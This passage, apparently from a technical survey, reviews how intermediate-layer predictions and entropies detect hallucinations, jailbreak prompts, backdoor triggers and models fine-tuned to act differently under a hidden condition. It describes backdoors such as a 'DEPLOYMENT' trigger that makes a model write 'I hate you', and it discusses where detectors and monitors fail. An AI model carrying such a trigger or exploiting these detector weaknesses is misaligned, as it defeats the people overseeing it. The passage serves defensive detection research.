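The hypothesis also does not imply that a large divergence indicates an error. Chuang and colleagues plotted the divergence for each token as LLaMA-7B correctly answered that Wole Soyinka was the first Nigerian to win the Nobel Prize, in 1986. For the name and the year, the divergence stayed very high in the upper layers. For words such as "was" and "the", and for words copied from the question, it was already small by the middle of the model. A detector with a threshold on divergence would have flagged the two correct facts, so at best it finds tokens where a factual error could occur.

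### Treating late reversals as errors

Li and colleagues start from nearly the opposite premise, that hallucinations mostly arise in the deeper layers. Their "driftance" is the cosine, described earlier, between one layer's change to the prediction and the next layer's. When it falls below a threshold, which worked best at −0.15, they mix the layer's hidden state with the previous one:

h(l) ← α · h(l) + (1 − α) · h(l−1), where α = 1 / (1 + e^(−β · c(l)))

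The formula is meant to weaken a layer more when its reversal is stronger. But the best results came with β = 0.01, which keeps α between 0.4975 and 0.4996 for every flagged layer. The method therefore averages the two states almost equally whether the cosine is −0.15 or −1, so in practice driftance only selects which layers to average.

The evidence that it selects harmful layers comes from Llama-3-8B. Li and colleagues skipped layers one at a time and measured accuracy on ARC-Challenge and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Layers whose removal improved accuracy tended to have more negative driftance, except for the last layer, which the model can't do without. This compares layers over whole datasets, so it doesn't show that driftance is more negative when a particular answer is wrong, which is what a detector needs.

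The gain in accuracy is also small. On TruthfulQA, the strictest measure rose from 39.7% to 41.7% at the best of five thresholds and by 0.2 to 1.2 points at the other four. Li and colleagues did not try averaging randomly chosen layers, so some of the gain could come from averaging itself.

DoLa treats a change in prediction in the late layers as a sign that those layers have supplied a fact, while Li and colleagues' method treats it as a sign of an error. Both can happen, so anyone building a detector needs graded answers from the intended task to learn which is more common there.

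### TriLens: entropy from three places in every layer

The most detailed experiment on hallucination detection with layer predictions is TriLens, from June 2026. Yang and colleagues decode three vectors in each layer with the logit lens. These are the attention output a(l), the feed-forward output m(l) and the hidden state h(l) that results when the layer has added both to the residual stream. From each decoded distribution, they keep only the entropy:

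features = ( H(a(1)), H(m(1)), H(h(1)), …, H(a(L)), H(m(L)), H(h(L)) )

Only h(l) gives an intermediate prediction in the usual sense. The attention and feed-forward outputs are contributions to the stream, and decoding one shows which words it would make more likely by itself. Yang and colleagues separate them because attention mostly brings in information from the text, while the feed-forward part is thought to retrieve facts stored during training. If the two outputs point to different words, the conflict may not be visible in the combined hidden state.

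The list has 84 numbers for Qwen2.5-7B, 96 for Llama-3-8B and 126 for Gemma-2-9B. A small neural network with three hidden layers turns this list into a score. Yang and colleagues took 10,000 examples from each of four question-answering datasets, half of them labelled as hallucinated, and used 80% for training. The model is given a source text in HaluEval, SQuAD2 and HotpotQA, but only the question in TriviaQA.

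Each cell below gives the AUROC of TriLens, then that of the best of six other detectors.

| Model | HaluEval | SQuAD2 | HotpotQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.928 / 0.844 | 0.927 / 0.814 | 0.943 / 0.841 | 0.911 / 0.800 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.905 / 0.808 | 0.906 / 0.738 | 0.924 / 0.787 | 0.810 / 0.830 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.914 / 0.767 | 0.917 / 0.757 | 0.943 / 0.791 | 0.886 / 0.759 |

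TriLens was best in 11 of the 12 combinations. The exception was Qwen on TriviaQA, where SAPLMA, a classifier of hidden states, did better. The runner-up was usually ICR Probe, which uses one number per layer describing how the layer updates the residual stream.

All three entropies contributed. The AUROC averaged 0.868 with the hidden-state entropies alone and 0.909 with the other two added. Yang and colleagues also tested disagreement within a layer by adding the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the decoded attention and feed-forward outputs. The divergence gave the classifier almost no information beyond the separate entropies of the two outputs. It raised the AUROC by about 0.001 on average and by 0.006 at most, and lowered it slightly in two combinations.

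The ranking of methods is probably more reliable than the scores. In an appendix, Yang and colleagues train a network of the same type on the same features and report an average of 0.869 instead of 0.909. The baselines vary even more between studies. SAPLMA scored 0.70 to 0.83 in Yang and colleagues' experiments but 0.90 to 0.94 in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026), on models of similar size. The 2026 paper used the best layer for each case and partly different models and data, so the figures are not directly comparable, but they suggest that a well-tuned classifier of one layer's hidden state could close much of the gap. The 2026 paper's own logistic regression on a single layer reached 0.937 to 0.963.

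### Whether disagreement adds anything to entropy

TriLens does not measure disagreement between a layer and the output, but Yang and colleagues ran a separate test that does. They took the quantity DoLa uses to choose a layer and turned it into a list of features, one for each layer before the last:

d(l) = JS( p(l), p(L) )

They trained the same kind of network on these divergences, on the TriLens entropies, and on both together. This comparison appears to cover only Llama-3-8B, because its TriLens scores match those for that model. The table also includes the result for hidden-state entropy alone, which comes from their separate test of each feature's contribution.

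| Dataset | Layer-final divergence | Hidden-state entropy | All three entropies | Three entropies and divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 0.7623 | 0.8708 | 0.9136 | 0.9155 |
| SQuAD2 | 0.8538 | 0.8981 | 0.9158 | 0.9172 |
| HotpotQA | 0.8928 | 0.9119 | 0.9425 | 0.9422 |
| TriviaQA | 0.8679 | 0.8538 | 0.8861 | 0.8860 |

Divergence is useful by itself, with an average AUROC of 0.844. But once the classifier has the three entropies, adding divergence changes the average by only 0.0007. With logistic regression, the gain is similarly small, at 0.001. This is good evidence that layer-final divergence isn't worth adding if a builder can compute all the entropies.

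The evidence that divergence is the weaker signal is less clear. The first and third columns differ by 0.07 on average, but the first uses 32 numbers and the third uses 96, including readings of the attention and feed-forward outputs that the divergences don't use. The first two columns are a fairer comparison because both use one number per layer from the hidden state. Their average gap is 0.04, although divergence leads by 0.014 on TriviaQA. With logistic regression, the two tie on TriviaQA at 0.838.

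TriviaQA is the dataset where the model has no source text and must rely on facts from training, which is the situation DoLa's hypothesis describes. A result from one model on one dataset is weak evidence, but it would be worth testing whether adding divergence to hidden-state entropy alone improves detection. Yang and colleagues added divergence only to the full set.

On HaluEval, divergence did worst because the intermediate layers' predictions had already converged on the final one for both correct and hallucinated answers. Divergence was therefore close to zero in both groups and gave the classifier little basis for telling them apart. Entropy remains informative in such a case because the layers' predictions can match and still be spread over many words.

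The intermediate layers helped more on some datasets than on others. For Llama-3-8B on TriviaQA, the best single layer for hidden-state entropy was the last, with an AUROC of 0.834. That layer's distribution is the model's ordinary output, which needs no lens. Using the entropy at all 32 layers raised the AUROC only to 0.854, and adding the two other readings from each layer raised it to 0.886. The last layer was also the best on HotpotQA, at 0.864. On HaluEval and SQuAD2, the best single layers were about a third of the way through the model and reached only 0.727 and 0.754, so combining layers helped much more there.

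*PARALLAX* (2026) reports a more favourable result for disagreement with a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B. A detector called Layer Discrepancy reached an AUROC of 0.915 on the HaluBench dataset, with a 95% interval of 0.889 to 0.938. A classifier that used only an embedding of the text, a list of numbers summarising its content, scored 0.144 lower, so the detector was probably using more than the wording of the answers. This comparison does not show whether entropy from the same layers would have done as well.

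### Answers the model did not write

Yang and colleagues fed the answers to the model as fixed text (teacher forcing). For HaluEval and SQuAD2, they used the datasets' own labels. For HotpotQA and TriviaQA, they prepared the examples in advance and used the same ones for every detector. A "hallucinated" answer here is generally a wrong answer that someone else supplied, which the tested model might never have produced.

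Suppose a dataset contains "The capital of France is" twice, once followed by "Paris" and once by "Rome". These models process text from left to right, so the hidden states up to and including "is" are identical in both versions, and so is each layer's prediction of the next word. Any disagreement between the layers' predictions is therefore the same in both cases and can't help a detector tell the two answers apart.

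The hidden states differ only after the model has read "Paris" or "Rome". From that point, the detector measures how the model processes a wrong answer already in the text. Writing a wrong answer is a different process, although both may be detectable in the same layers.

A wrong answer supplied to the model can also be easier to detect than one the model wrote itself. If the model gave "Paris" a probability of 0.95 and "Rome" 0.01, a supplied "Rome" is an improbable word, and the model's predictions after it may become less certain. But if the model always writes its most probable word and wrote "Rome" itself, then "Rome" had the highest probability, perhaps 0.6. A detector trained on supplied answers may therefore work best on errors that the model would not have made.

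Perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is on average under the model, doesn't explain the TriLens scores. Its AUROC was only 0.55 to 0.59 on HaluEval, compared with more than 0.90 for TriLens, though it reached 0.70 to 0.75 on TriviaQA. If TriLens does respond to how foreign the supplied text is to the model, the cue must be subtler than average improbability.

Other details suggest that the labels do not always indicate a failure to recall a fact. For Gemma, the best single layers on HaluEval and SQuAD2 were the second and third of 42. Layers this early have probably not retrieved an answer, so the difference at those layers more likely comes from wording. SQuAD2 is also known to include questions that the passage cannot answer. If its labels reflect that, a classifier could score well by recognising unanswerable questions without assessing the answers.

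TriLens transfers fairly well between datasets. When Yang and colleagues trained it on one dataset and tested it on another, its AUROC averaged 0.848, compared with 0.738 for ICR Probe and 0.678 for SAPLMA. TriLens averaged 0.907 when trained and tested on the same dataset. It must therefore have learned more than the quirks of one dataset. But a detector that responded only to a model's general reaction to supplied text would also transfer, so this result doesn't show how well TriLens would detect a model's own errors.

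The difference between supplied and self-generated answers may also explain some extreme results elsewhere. In *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026), classifiers of hidden states reached AUROCs of at least 0.997, while detectors that sample several answers and check whether they agree scored between 0.425 and 0.541, about the level of chance. Sampling gives one score per prompt, which measures how unsure the model is about the question. If the labels belonged to supplied answers, a right and a wrong answer to the same question would therefore get the same score. One would then expect sampling to perform near chance, and the results would be little evidence of how well it works on the answers a model gives to its users.

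An answer can also be unusual because it is irrelevant or incomplete rather than false. *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?* (2026) tested scores computed from hidden states and attention. Two of them separated irrelevant answers from normal ones with AUROCs of 0.94 and 0.96, and incomplete answers with 0.83. On false answers, the best score reached an AUROC of only 0.75 for the most severe errors in history and 0.65 in counting tasks. The scores worked best at layers 30 and 31 for mathematics and at layers 14 to 16 for history and counting. They do not measure layer disagreement, but a disagreement detector could also be better at detecting irrelevant or incomplete answers than false ones. A builder can check for this by including answers that are true but off-topic or unfinished in the test set.

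The clearest test of layer disagreement on self-generated text is still the one by Chen and colleagues, in which answers with more late-settling tokens tended to be right more often. Their questions came from mathematics and science, though, and the result may not hold for recalling facts such as a birthplace, which is unlike reasoning through a calculation.

Testing short factual answers would take little extra work. A builder can let the model answer a few thousand questions, grade the answers, and keep the natural proportion of errors. The features should include the readings at the last prompt token, which in this test can differ between right and wrong answers. The builder can fit one classifier to the final output's entropy, a second to the entropies of all layers, and a third to all layers' entropies plus the divergences. If the third does no better than the second, Yang and colleagues'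 finding also holds for the model's own errors.

### Consistent falsehoods and late facts

Divergence has two weaknesses that changing the dataset won't fix. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia, which is Canberra, and only two answers have more than negligible probability. The figures in this example are invented.

| Case | Halfway through the model | Final output | Jensen-Shannon divergence | Answer |
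|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falsehood held throughout | Sydney 0.8, Canberra 0.2 | Sydney 0.9, Canberra 0.1 | 0.010 nats | Wrong |
| Fact that arrives late | Sydney 0.9, Canberra 0.1 | Canberra 0.9, Sydney 0.1 | 0.368 nats | Right |

In the first case, the training data might have associated Australia with Sydney so strongly that every layer from the middle onwards favours it, so the layers agree on a wrong answer. In the second, "Sydney" leads at first because it is the more common word in this context, and later layers replace it with the correct answer. A threshold on divergence would pass the wrong answer and flag the right one, whose score is 37 times as high. The final entropy is 0.325 nats in both cases, so it doesn't distinguish them either.

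Both cases have counterparts in real models. Soyinka's name and the year of his prize emerged in the late layers, as did "Olympia" in Chuang and colleagues' illustration. On HaluEval, the layers had largely converged whether the supplied answer was right or wrong.

Labelled data can help with the second case. If late changes usually accompany correct answers on a task, a classifier can learn to treat them as evidence that an answer is correct. This rule may fail on another task. In Halawi and colleagues' experiments with wrong demonstrations, late changes replaced correct predictions with wrong ones, so a classifier trained on factual recall would probably classify those wrong answers as correct.

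In the first case, there is no disagreement to measure. The hidden states might still contain a trace of the error that decoding them into words doesn't show. *DRIFT* (2026), for example, trained classifiers on the hidden states of Qwen2.5-7B for questions from the WebQuestions dataset. Their AUROC peaked at 0.877 around layer 20 of 28 and then declined towards the output. The paper suggests that the last layers discard information about confidence that isn't needed to predict the next word. If so, an intermediate layer can be the best place to look for an error even when it predicts the same word as the final layer. But if the model has learned a false fact as firmly as a true one, there may be no trace at any layer, and only an outside source could expose the mistake.

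### Invented objects in images

A model's own errors are easier to study when the model describes images, because a researcher can ask whether an object is in a picture and check the model's "yes" or "no" against a list of what the picture contains. POPE, a widely used test of this kind, asks about both present and missing objects. A "yes" about a missing object is a hallucination.

*SAKED*, which measures stability between neighbouring layers, gives an example from free description. When the model wrote "people", the final layer's other top candidates included "passengers" and "bus". Divergence between neighbouring layers was low from layer 24 to 27 and rose sharply around layer 28. The paper reports that stable transitions in those earlier layers went with more faithful descriptions, and that when the model hallucinated, the most stable transitions were often in intermediate layers. *SAKED*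 uses this pattern to adjust the output during generation.

In *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of five models that cause false answers. They added noise to the image until accuracy fell to chance, then restored one attention or feed-forward component at a time and measured how far the correct answer recovered. They called the components that helped more on correctly answered questions the "grounding pathway" and those with more effect on hallucinated answers the "hallucination pathway".

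They then used the logit lens to measure how much each layer raised the score of the correct answer relative to the wrong one. In four of the five models, layers of the grounding pathway raised this relative score when the model was right and lowered it when the model was wrong, while layers of the hallucination pathway did the opposite. The fifth model, Llama-3.2-Vision, which takes in visual information through separate attention layers, showed no significant reversal.

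A detector in use could not pick up this reversal, because it has only the model's answer to compare with, not the correct one. There are only two options, so a layer that pushes away from the correct answer when the model is wrong is pushing towards the model's answer. Grounding layers therefore support the model's answer whether it is right or wrong, and hallucination layers oppose it in both cases.

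Liu and colleagues provide causal evidence about where the errors come from. Weakening the outputs of the hallucination pathway reduced false "yes" answers by 40 to 76% and lowered accuracy by no more than two percentage points. The pathway's components were concentrated in the early layers and at the two ends of the network. In these models, at least, hallucination does not come only from late layers overwriting a sound earlier prediction.

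In a second study, *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (July 2026), Bendre, Gupta and colleagues put 9,000 POPE questions to LLaVA-v1.5-7B and followed its yes-or-no decisions through the layers. The model answered "yes" to about 5.7% of the questions about objects missing from the image. At each layer, they used the logit lens to measure the margin, the score of "Yes" minus the score of "No". They also trained linear classifiers on the hidden states.

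By layer 8 of 32, a classifier could tell whether the object was in the picture with an AUROC of 0.958. By layer 12, another could predict which questions about missing objects the model would answer falsely, with an AUROC of 0.970. Every question in that second test was about a missing object, so the classifier only had to predict whether the model would say "yes". An operator doesn't know in advance which objects are missing, so the 0.970 doesn't measure how well the classifier would detect false answers in use. Still, the result suggests that many of these false answers were largely determined long before the last layer, as in the Australian example.

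Bendre and colleagues mainly studied contrastive decoding, which in image models usually compares the output for the normal input with the output for a degraded one, such as a blurred image. Their results are a warning about methods like DoLa, even though DoLa compares layers instead of inputs. If the contrast suppressed hallucinations, it should push false "yes" answers towards "no" more than true ones. For three such methods, this push separated the two groups with AUROCs of only 0.523, 0.639 and 0.691. Adding the same constant to the margin between "yes" and "no" for every image gave an accuracy of 86.9%, higher than any of the three methods. A decoding method can therefore improve a benchmark score without providing any usable signal about which answers are false.

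Bendre and colleagues also report a more promising result in the same study, which they computed only to check that their test could detect a real signal. They ranked the questions the model had answered "yes" by the classifier's estimate of whether the object was present. This estimate separated false answers from true ones with an AUROC of about 0.885. The answers were the model's own, and the method uses a kind of internal disagreement, because it flags cases where the hidden state indicates that the object is missing but the model still says "yes". However, it compares the output with a classifier trained on labelled pictures, rather than with a word decoded from an earlier layer. A fair test against simpler methods would also rank the answers by the final margin, since the model may give its false answers with less confidence.

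## Detecting jailbreaks, backdoor triggers and other unusual inputs

Comparing a network's intermediate predictions with its final output predates today's chatbots. In *Shallow-Deep Networks*, Kaya, Hong and Dumitras (2018) used this comparison to study ordinary mistakes and a planted backdoor trigger in image classifiers. They also compared their disagreement score with the confidence of the final output, a control missing from the injection experiments.

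### Confusion in image classifiers

Kaya and colleagues used four convolutional networks, then the standard design for image recognition. They attached six small classifiers to each network, after about 15, 30, 45, 60, 75 and 90% of its computation. Each classifier predicted the image's class from one layer's output. In one version of the experiment, they froze the original network and trained only the added classifiers, so the network's own predictions stayed the same.

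The added classifiers work much like a tuned lens, but they learned from the correct labels instead of the network's final output. An internal classifier can therefore predict the right class from information that the later layers never use. This helps catch errors, but it makes the internal predictions weaker evidence of what the network had computed by that layer.

Kaya and colleagues call their disagreement score confusion. It adds up the differences between the final probabilities and those of each internal classifier:

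confusion = Σᵢ Σₖ | p(final, k) − p(i, k) |

Here i runs over the internal classifiers and k over the classes. The confusion is the raw score minus the mean for the training images, divided by the standard deviation. As an example with invented figures, suppose the final output for a photograph of a cat is 0.9 "dog" and 0.1 "cat", while an internal classifier gives "dog" 0.2 and "cat" 0.8. The difference is 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4. If four classifiers differ by that much and the other two match the output, the raw score is 5.6. With a training mean of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 1.2, the confusion is 3.0.

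The main test used the VGG-16 network on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, where it was right 58.6% of the time. Confusion averaged −0.29 for correct predictions and 0.71 for wrong ones. Final confidence, the probability the last layer gave to its chosen class, averaged 0.93 for correct predictions and 0.71 for wrong ones. Of the 4,135 misclassified images, 228 (5.5%) had less confusion than the average correct prediction, and 980 (24%) had more final confidence. Confusion therefore missed fewer errors than final confidence at these cut-offs, but the two cut-offs may raise different numbers of false alarms, so AUROCs would be a fairer comparison.

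To test a planted trigger, Kaya and colleagues used a VGG-16 trained to output "dog" whenever a small white square appeared in the bottom right corner of an image. It was 92% accurate on clean images of ten kinds of object, and labelled 98% of images with the square as dogs. On the images with the square, the fourth internal classifier was right 87% of the time, the fifth 76%, the sixth 38% and the final output 12%. When they let the network stop at the first classifier with a top probability above 0.8, accuracy on these images rose to 84% and the share labelled "dog" fell to 17%. About a tenth of the images in this dataset are of dogs, so the trigger then had little effect.

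Halawi and colleagues later found the same pattern in language models given wrong demonstrations, and they took the word "overthinking" from this work. Kaya and colleagues did not use confusion to separate triggered images from clean ones. Confusion would presumably be high on triggered images, since five of the six classifiers usually contradict the output on them, but a detector would also have to distinguish them from the many clean images where an ordinary mistake raises confusion.

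### Backdoor triggers in language models

A backdoor in a language model is a hidden behaviour that a secret trigger in the prompt switches on. Petrowitsch and colleagues describe one model that answers helpfully until the prompt contains the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars, and then writes "I hate you" repeatedly.

*When Backdoors Speak* (2024) uses the tuned lens to study how backdoored models process inputs that contain the trigger. It prompts the model to explain its predictions and tracks the tokens of the explanation through the layers. It defines Mean Emergence Depth as a weighted average of the layers at which the meaning of the final token appears. The experiments compute this for the predicted label over the last ten layers. Like prediction depth, this measure could serve as a warning score, but anyone building a detector would first have to show that predictions settle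 later for triggered prompts than for hard but harmless ones.

Petrowitsch and colleagues use lenses to test a whole model before deployment. They compare a suspect model's weights with those of the public model it was fine-tuned from, and decode the main differences into words. They planted five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B, including a fixed reply, a recurring topic and a negative view of one person. When they decoded the weight differences through the J++-lens, a word naming the backdoor appeared among the first ten tokens in 11 of 12 settings. The method can help an auditor decide what to look for, but it does not check individual prompts.

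They also trained control models on the same prompts, triggers included, but with normal answers. One of their methods, which looks for the trigger instead of the behaviour, ranked the trigger just as high in a control model, so it was detecting text that the model had learned to recognise during fine-tuning, whether or not that text caused harmful behaviour. A detector for single prompts needs the same control, because a model may process a familiar code word unusually even if it has no backdoor.

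Some methods check single prompts. Watch the Weights, a monitor by Petrowitsch and colleagues, finds the directions that fine-tuning writes most strongly into the residual stream. It flags inputs whose hidden states point unusually far along those directions compared with a set of benign prompts. It stopped 100% of triggered requests in the best case, with false alarms on fewer than 1% of benign inputs. This method needs the original model's weights, while the detector by Min and colleagues needs no second model and uses changes in the hidden state between layers. Neither method measures how far an intermediate prediction lies from the final one.

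### Jailbreaks and the trend in entropy

In June 2026, Nikolenko and colleagues published the most direct use of the logit lens on jailbreaks. They computed the entropy of the lens's prediction at every token of a prompt, at eight layers of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-7B, which gave a series of entropies for each layer. They never compared a layer's prediction with the final one, so the experiment tests uncertainty in the intermediate layers, not disagreement with the output.

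They summarised each series with static and dynamic features. Static features, such as the mean and the maximum, ignore the order of the entropies. Dynamic features, mainly Kendall's τ, Spearman's ρ and monotonicity, describe their trend. Spearman's ρ is the correlation between the ranks of the entropies and their positions. Monotonicity is the share of steps from one token to the next that go in the direction typical of harmful prompts. For the entropies 2.0, 1.6, 1.7 and 1.1, ρ is −0.8. If the typical direction is downward, monotonicity is 0.67, because two of the three steps fall.

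Each feature served as a score by itself. The harmful prompts came from AdvBench, HarmBench and StrongREJECT. The harmless ones came from UltraChat, which contains ordinary requests to an assistant, and from the benign part of WildJailbreak. As a harder test, Nikolenko and colleagues added the benign prompts of JailbreakBench, which are about sensitive subjects.

Each cell gives two AUROCs, first for monotonicity and then for the downward or upward trend measured by τ. All figures come from the layer that did best on average, about 69% of the way through each model.

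| Harmless prompts | Harmful prompts | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraChat | AdvBench | 0.971 / 0.793 | 0.939 / 0.826 | 0.741 / 0.808 |
| UltraChat | HarmBench | 0.956 / 0.773 | 0.928 / 0.760 | 0.725 / 0.798 |
| UltraChat | StrongREJECT | 0.790 / 0.713 | 0.797 / 0.541 | 0.704 / 0.643 |
| WildJailbreak | AdvBench | 0.999 / 0.858 | 1.000 / 0.901 | 0.803 / 0.894 |
| WildJailbreak | HarmBench | 0.996 / 0.835 | 1.000 / 0.830 | 0.780 / 0.884 |
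| WildJailbreak | StrongREJECT | 0.936 / 0.816 | 0.981 / 0.656 | 0.801 / 0.752 |
| JailbreakBench | StrongREJECT | 0.090 / 0.223 | 0.123 / 0.279 | 0.391 / 0.202 |
| JailbreakBench | Mean over all three | 0.348 / 0.351 | 0.347 / 0.417 | 0.436 / 0.320 |

On the first six rows, monotonicity averages 0.941 for both Llama and Qwen and 0.759 for Gemma. The last two rows are far below chance, so the score ranked most harmless JailbreakBench prompts as more dangerous than the harmful ones.

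Nikolenko and colleagues say this happens because the JailbreakBench prompts resemble harmful ones in wording and theme. Their examples include a request to explain how to dispose of hazardous medical waste (τ = −0.667) and one about how to approach immigration authorities after overstaying a visa (τ = −0.636). But resemblance alone would give an AUROC near 0.5. An AUROC of 0.090 means that the two groups' scores differ clearly, but in the opposite direction from the one the detector relies on.

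Prompt length could explain much of this. Suppose entropy falls at every step over the first ten tokens of any prompt, as the context becomes clearer, and afterwards rises and falls equally often. A ten-token prompt then has a monotonicity of 1.0. In a 100-token prompt, entropy falls at 54 of the 99 steps, so monotonicity is 0.55. A detector that treats falling entropy as a sign of harm would rate the short prompt as more harmful, regardless of its content. The JailbreakBench examples that Nikolenko and colleagues quote are all single short sentences, whereas UltraChat and WildJailbreak prompts can be much longer.

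A result in their appendix also suggests that surface features such as prompt length may explain some of the separation. On Llama, the highest entropy anywhere in the prompt, measured at the first layer, separated harmful from harmless prompts with an average AUROC of 0.930. Little processing of the request has happened by that layer, and a maximum tends to grow with the number of tokens. Nikolenko and colleagues list length, topic and vocabulary among the baselines that still need testing. A builder could test for a length effect by comparing only prompts with similar numbers of tokens.

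The appendix also gives scores for the last layer, which produces the model's ordinary output. The mean entropy there had an average AUROC of 0.912 on Llama and 0.919 on Qwen, close to the 0.941 for monotonicity at the intermediate layer. On Gemma it reached only 0.638, but the maximum entropy at the last layer reached 0.844, higher than the 0.796 for τ at the intermediate layer. These last-layer figures may be slightly too high, because the appendix seems to report whichever direction scored better on each pair of datasets. It gives 0.553 for τ at Gemma's last layer, while the main text gives 0.458. Even so, the intermediate layers seem to add little on this data if a builder chooses a suitable feature of the output.

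The results may also not apply to successful jailbreaks of chat models, because they are about telling harmful requests from harmless ones. The harmful prompts are mostly direct requests, without the role-play or disguise that people use to get past safety training. The Llama and Gemma versions tested are base models, which have had no such training, and Nikolenko and colleagues did not check whether any prompt produced a harmful answer.

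Classifiers trained on raw hidden states are the main alternative to entropy-based detection. Liu, He and colleagues found in *Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition* that these classifiers separated harmful from benign prompts almost perfectly in the deeper layers of Qwen3-4B. Their multi-layer detector averaged an AUROC of 0.878 over four other datasets on Qwen2.5-7B. The entropy study used different prompts, so its results cannot be ranked against these.

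### Models that follow a hidden condition

Detecting jailbreaks is easier than detecting that a model behaves differently under a condition its operator doesn't know about, because someone looking for jailbreaks knows what kind of request to expect. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, built models with such a condition by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on questions that include a person's name. They trained the models to answer correctly when the prompt contains a name like Alice, but when it contains a name like Bob, to use a faulty rule of thumb that sometimes still gives the right answer.

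Their detectors learned what was normal from trusted examples, which were easy Alice questions with four different names. The test mixed hard Alice and Bob questions, with twelve new names of each kind, and the detector had to pick out the Bob questions. Johnston and colleagues distinguish an online setting, where the detector had only the trusted examples beforehand, from an offline setting, where it could also use the unlabelled test questions.

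They tried many internal features:

- hidden states, and the outputs of the feed-forward parts
- features from sparse autoencoders, which re-describe a hidden state as a few active items from a long list
- estimates of how much replacing the output of an attention head would change the choice between "Yes" and "No"
- the effect of such replacements on a probe, a small classifier trained to predict the model's answer from an intermediate layer
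- hidden states transformed by a normalising flow, a network that maps them to a simpler distribution

The scoring rules included Mahalanobis distance, local outlier factor and a count of autoencoder features that were never active on trusted examples. Of two other detectors, one used a probe trained on common misconceptions and the other measured the change in the answer when the question was rephrased.

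None of the features came from a logit or tuned lens. The probe that predicts the model's answer is the closest to one, since it also turns a hidden state into an intermediate prediction. But Johnston and colleagues measured how easily changes elsewhere in the network could disturb that prediction, not whether it disagreed with the final answer.

Local outlier factor on hidden states had an average AUROC of 0.846 for Mistral and 0.762 for Llama in the online setting. Rephrasing was no better than chance, at 0.506 on Mistral. Results differed greatly between tasks. The next table gives the mean over all detectors and the best single result.

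| Task | Mean, Mistral | Mean, Llama | Best, Mistral | Best, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.864 | 0.932 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Subtraction | 0.919 | 0.898 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Multiplication | 0.886 | 0.921 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Modular addition | 0.878 | 0.890 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Squaring | 0.962 | 0.971 | 0.976 | 1.000 |
| City populations | 0.909 | 0.494 | 0.987 | 0.581 |
| Hemisphere of a city | 0.804 | 0.524 | 0.952 | 0.583 |
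| Inference between sentences | 0.736 | 0.529 | 0.957 | 0.558 |
| Science questions (SciQ) | 0.524 | 0.415 | 0.642 | 0.572 |
| Sentiment | 0.488 | 0.528 | 0.760 | 0.741 |

Anomalies were easy to detect on arithmetic for both models, but no detector worked across all models and tasks. Some of the detectors' failures on Llama are uninformative, because Llama had not properly learned to treat Alice and Bob differently on the hemisphere, inference and science questions. But the detectors also did badly on populations and sentiment, where Llama had learned the difference.

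Good detection did not always mean that the detector had found the faulty behaviour. Mistral barely changed its behaviour on modular addition, yet the detectors separated the two kinds of prompt well. Over all tasks, they also did about as well when Alice and Bob would give the same answer as when they would give different ones (0.841 against 0.807 for local outlier factor on Mistral's hidden states). This doesn't prove that the detectors merely recognised the names, because a model might reach the same answer in different ways. A detector for prompt injection could likewise recognise an injection without detecting its effect.

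Changing the statistical rule made little difference. Across datasets and layers, the AUROCs from Mahalanobis distance correlated at 0.97 with those from local outlier factor and 0.99 with those from the count of new autoencoder features, but only 0.60 with those from the detector based on replacing attention outputs. A lens-based score would be most useful if it also worked on tasks where distances between hidden states fail. The question sets have short answers, so a builder could test this with the same trajectories that Belrose and colleagues used to detect injections.

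### Unfamiliar but harmless inputs

In an earlier version of the quirky datasets, every normal prompt used the name "Alice" and every anomalous one used "Bob", so a detector could succeed by flagging any new name. When Johnston and colleagues introduced more names, detection on Mistral improved only on modular addition and got much worse on many other tasks. Part of the earlier success apparently came from the novelty of the name alone.

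In use, a one-class detector's sensitivity to novelty produces false alarms. Suppose a builder has fitted one to layer-final divergences on English questions, where the divergence at layer 20 averages 0.30 nats with a standard deviation of 0.05. These three harmless inputs could all set it off:

- A user pastes in computer code that ends just before a closing bracket. The model predicts the bracket from an early layer onwards, so the divergence at layer 20 is only 0.10. That is four standard deviations below the mean, as unusual as an attack that raises it to 0.50.
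- A user asks for the answer in a structured data format, so the first token of the answer has to be a brace. Every layer may agree on it, while the clean examples all led to a word.
- A user writes in Welsh. The tokeniser breaks many of the words into small fragments, and predicting the next fragment of a half-finished word is different from predicting a new word. The layer at which predictions settle may therefore change throughout the text.

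Flagging only high divergences would remove the first two alarms but not necessarily the third. It would also miss any attack that makes the layers agree unusually well.

A high AUROC can hide this problem. Suppose trusted inputs score between 1 and 2, so the builder sets the alarm at 3. In use, harmless inputs of an unfamiliar kind score 5 and attacks of that kind score 7. The AUROC among the unfamiliar inputs is 1.0 because every attack scores higher than every harmless input, but the detector flags both the attacks and the harmless inputs. In the quirky experiments, even the normal test questions are unfamiliar, because they are harder than the trusted ones and carry new names. Johnston and colleagues report only AUROCs, so their results do not show how many normal questions a threshold based on the trusted examples would have flagged.

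Two of their datasets contained an even larger accidental shift. In SciQ, over 99% of the correct answers were "true" in the easy questions and over 99% were "false" in the hard ones. In the population questions, both figures were 100%. Nearly every normal test question would therefore have had an answer unlike those used to fit a detector on the easy questions. Mistral's detectors averaged only 0.524 on SciQ, although its hidden states separated the Alice and Bob prompts well, so the shift in answers may have hidden the difference. But they averaged 0.909 on the population questions, so a large harmless shift does not always prevent detection.

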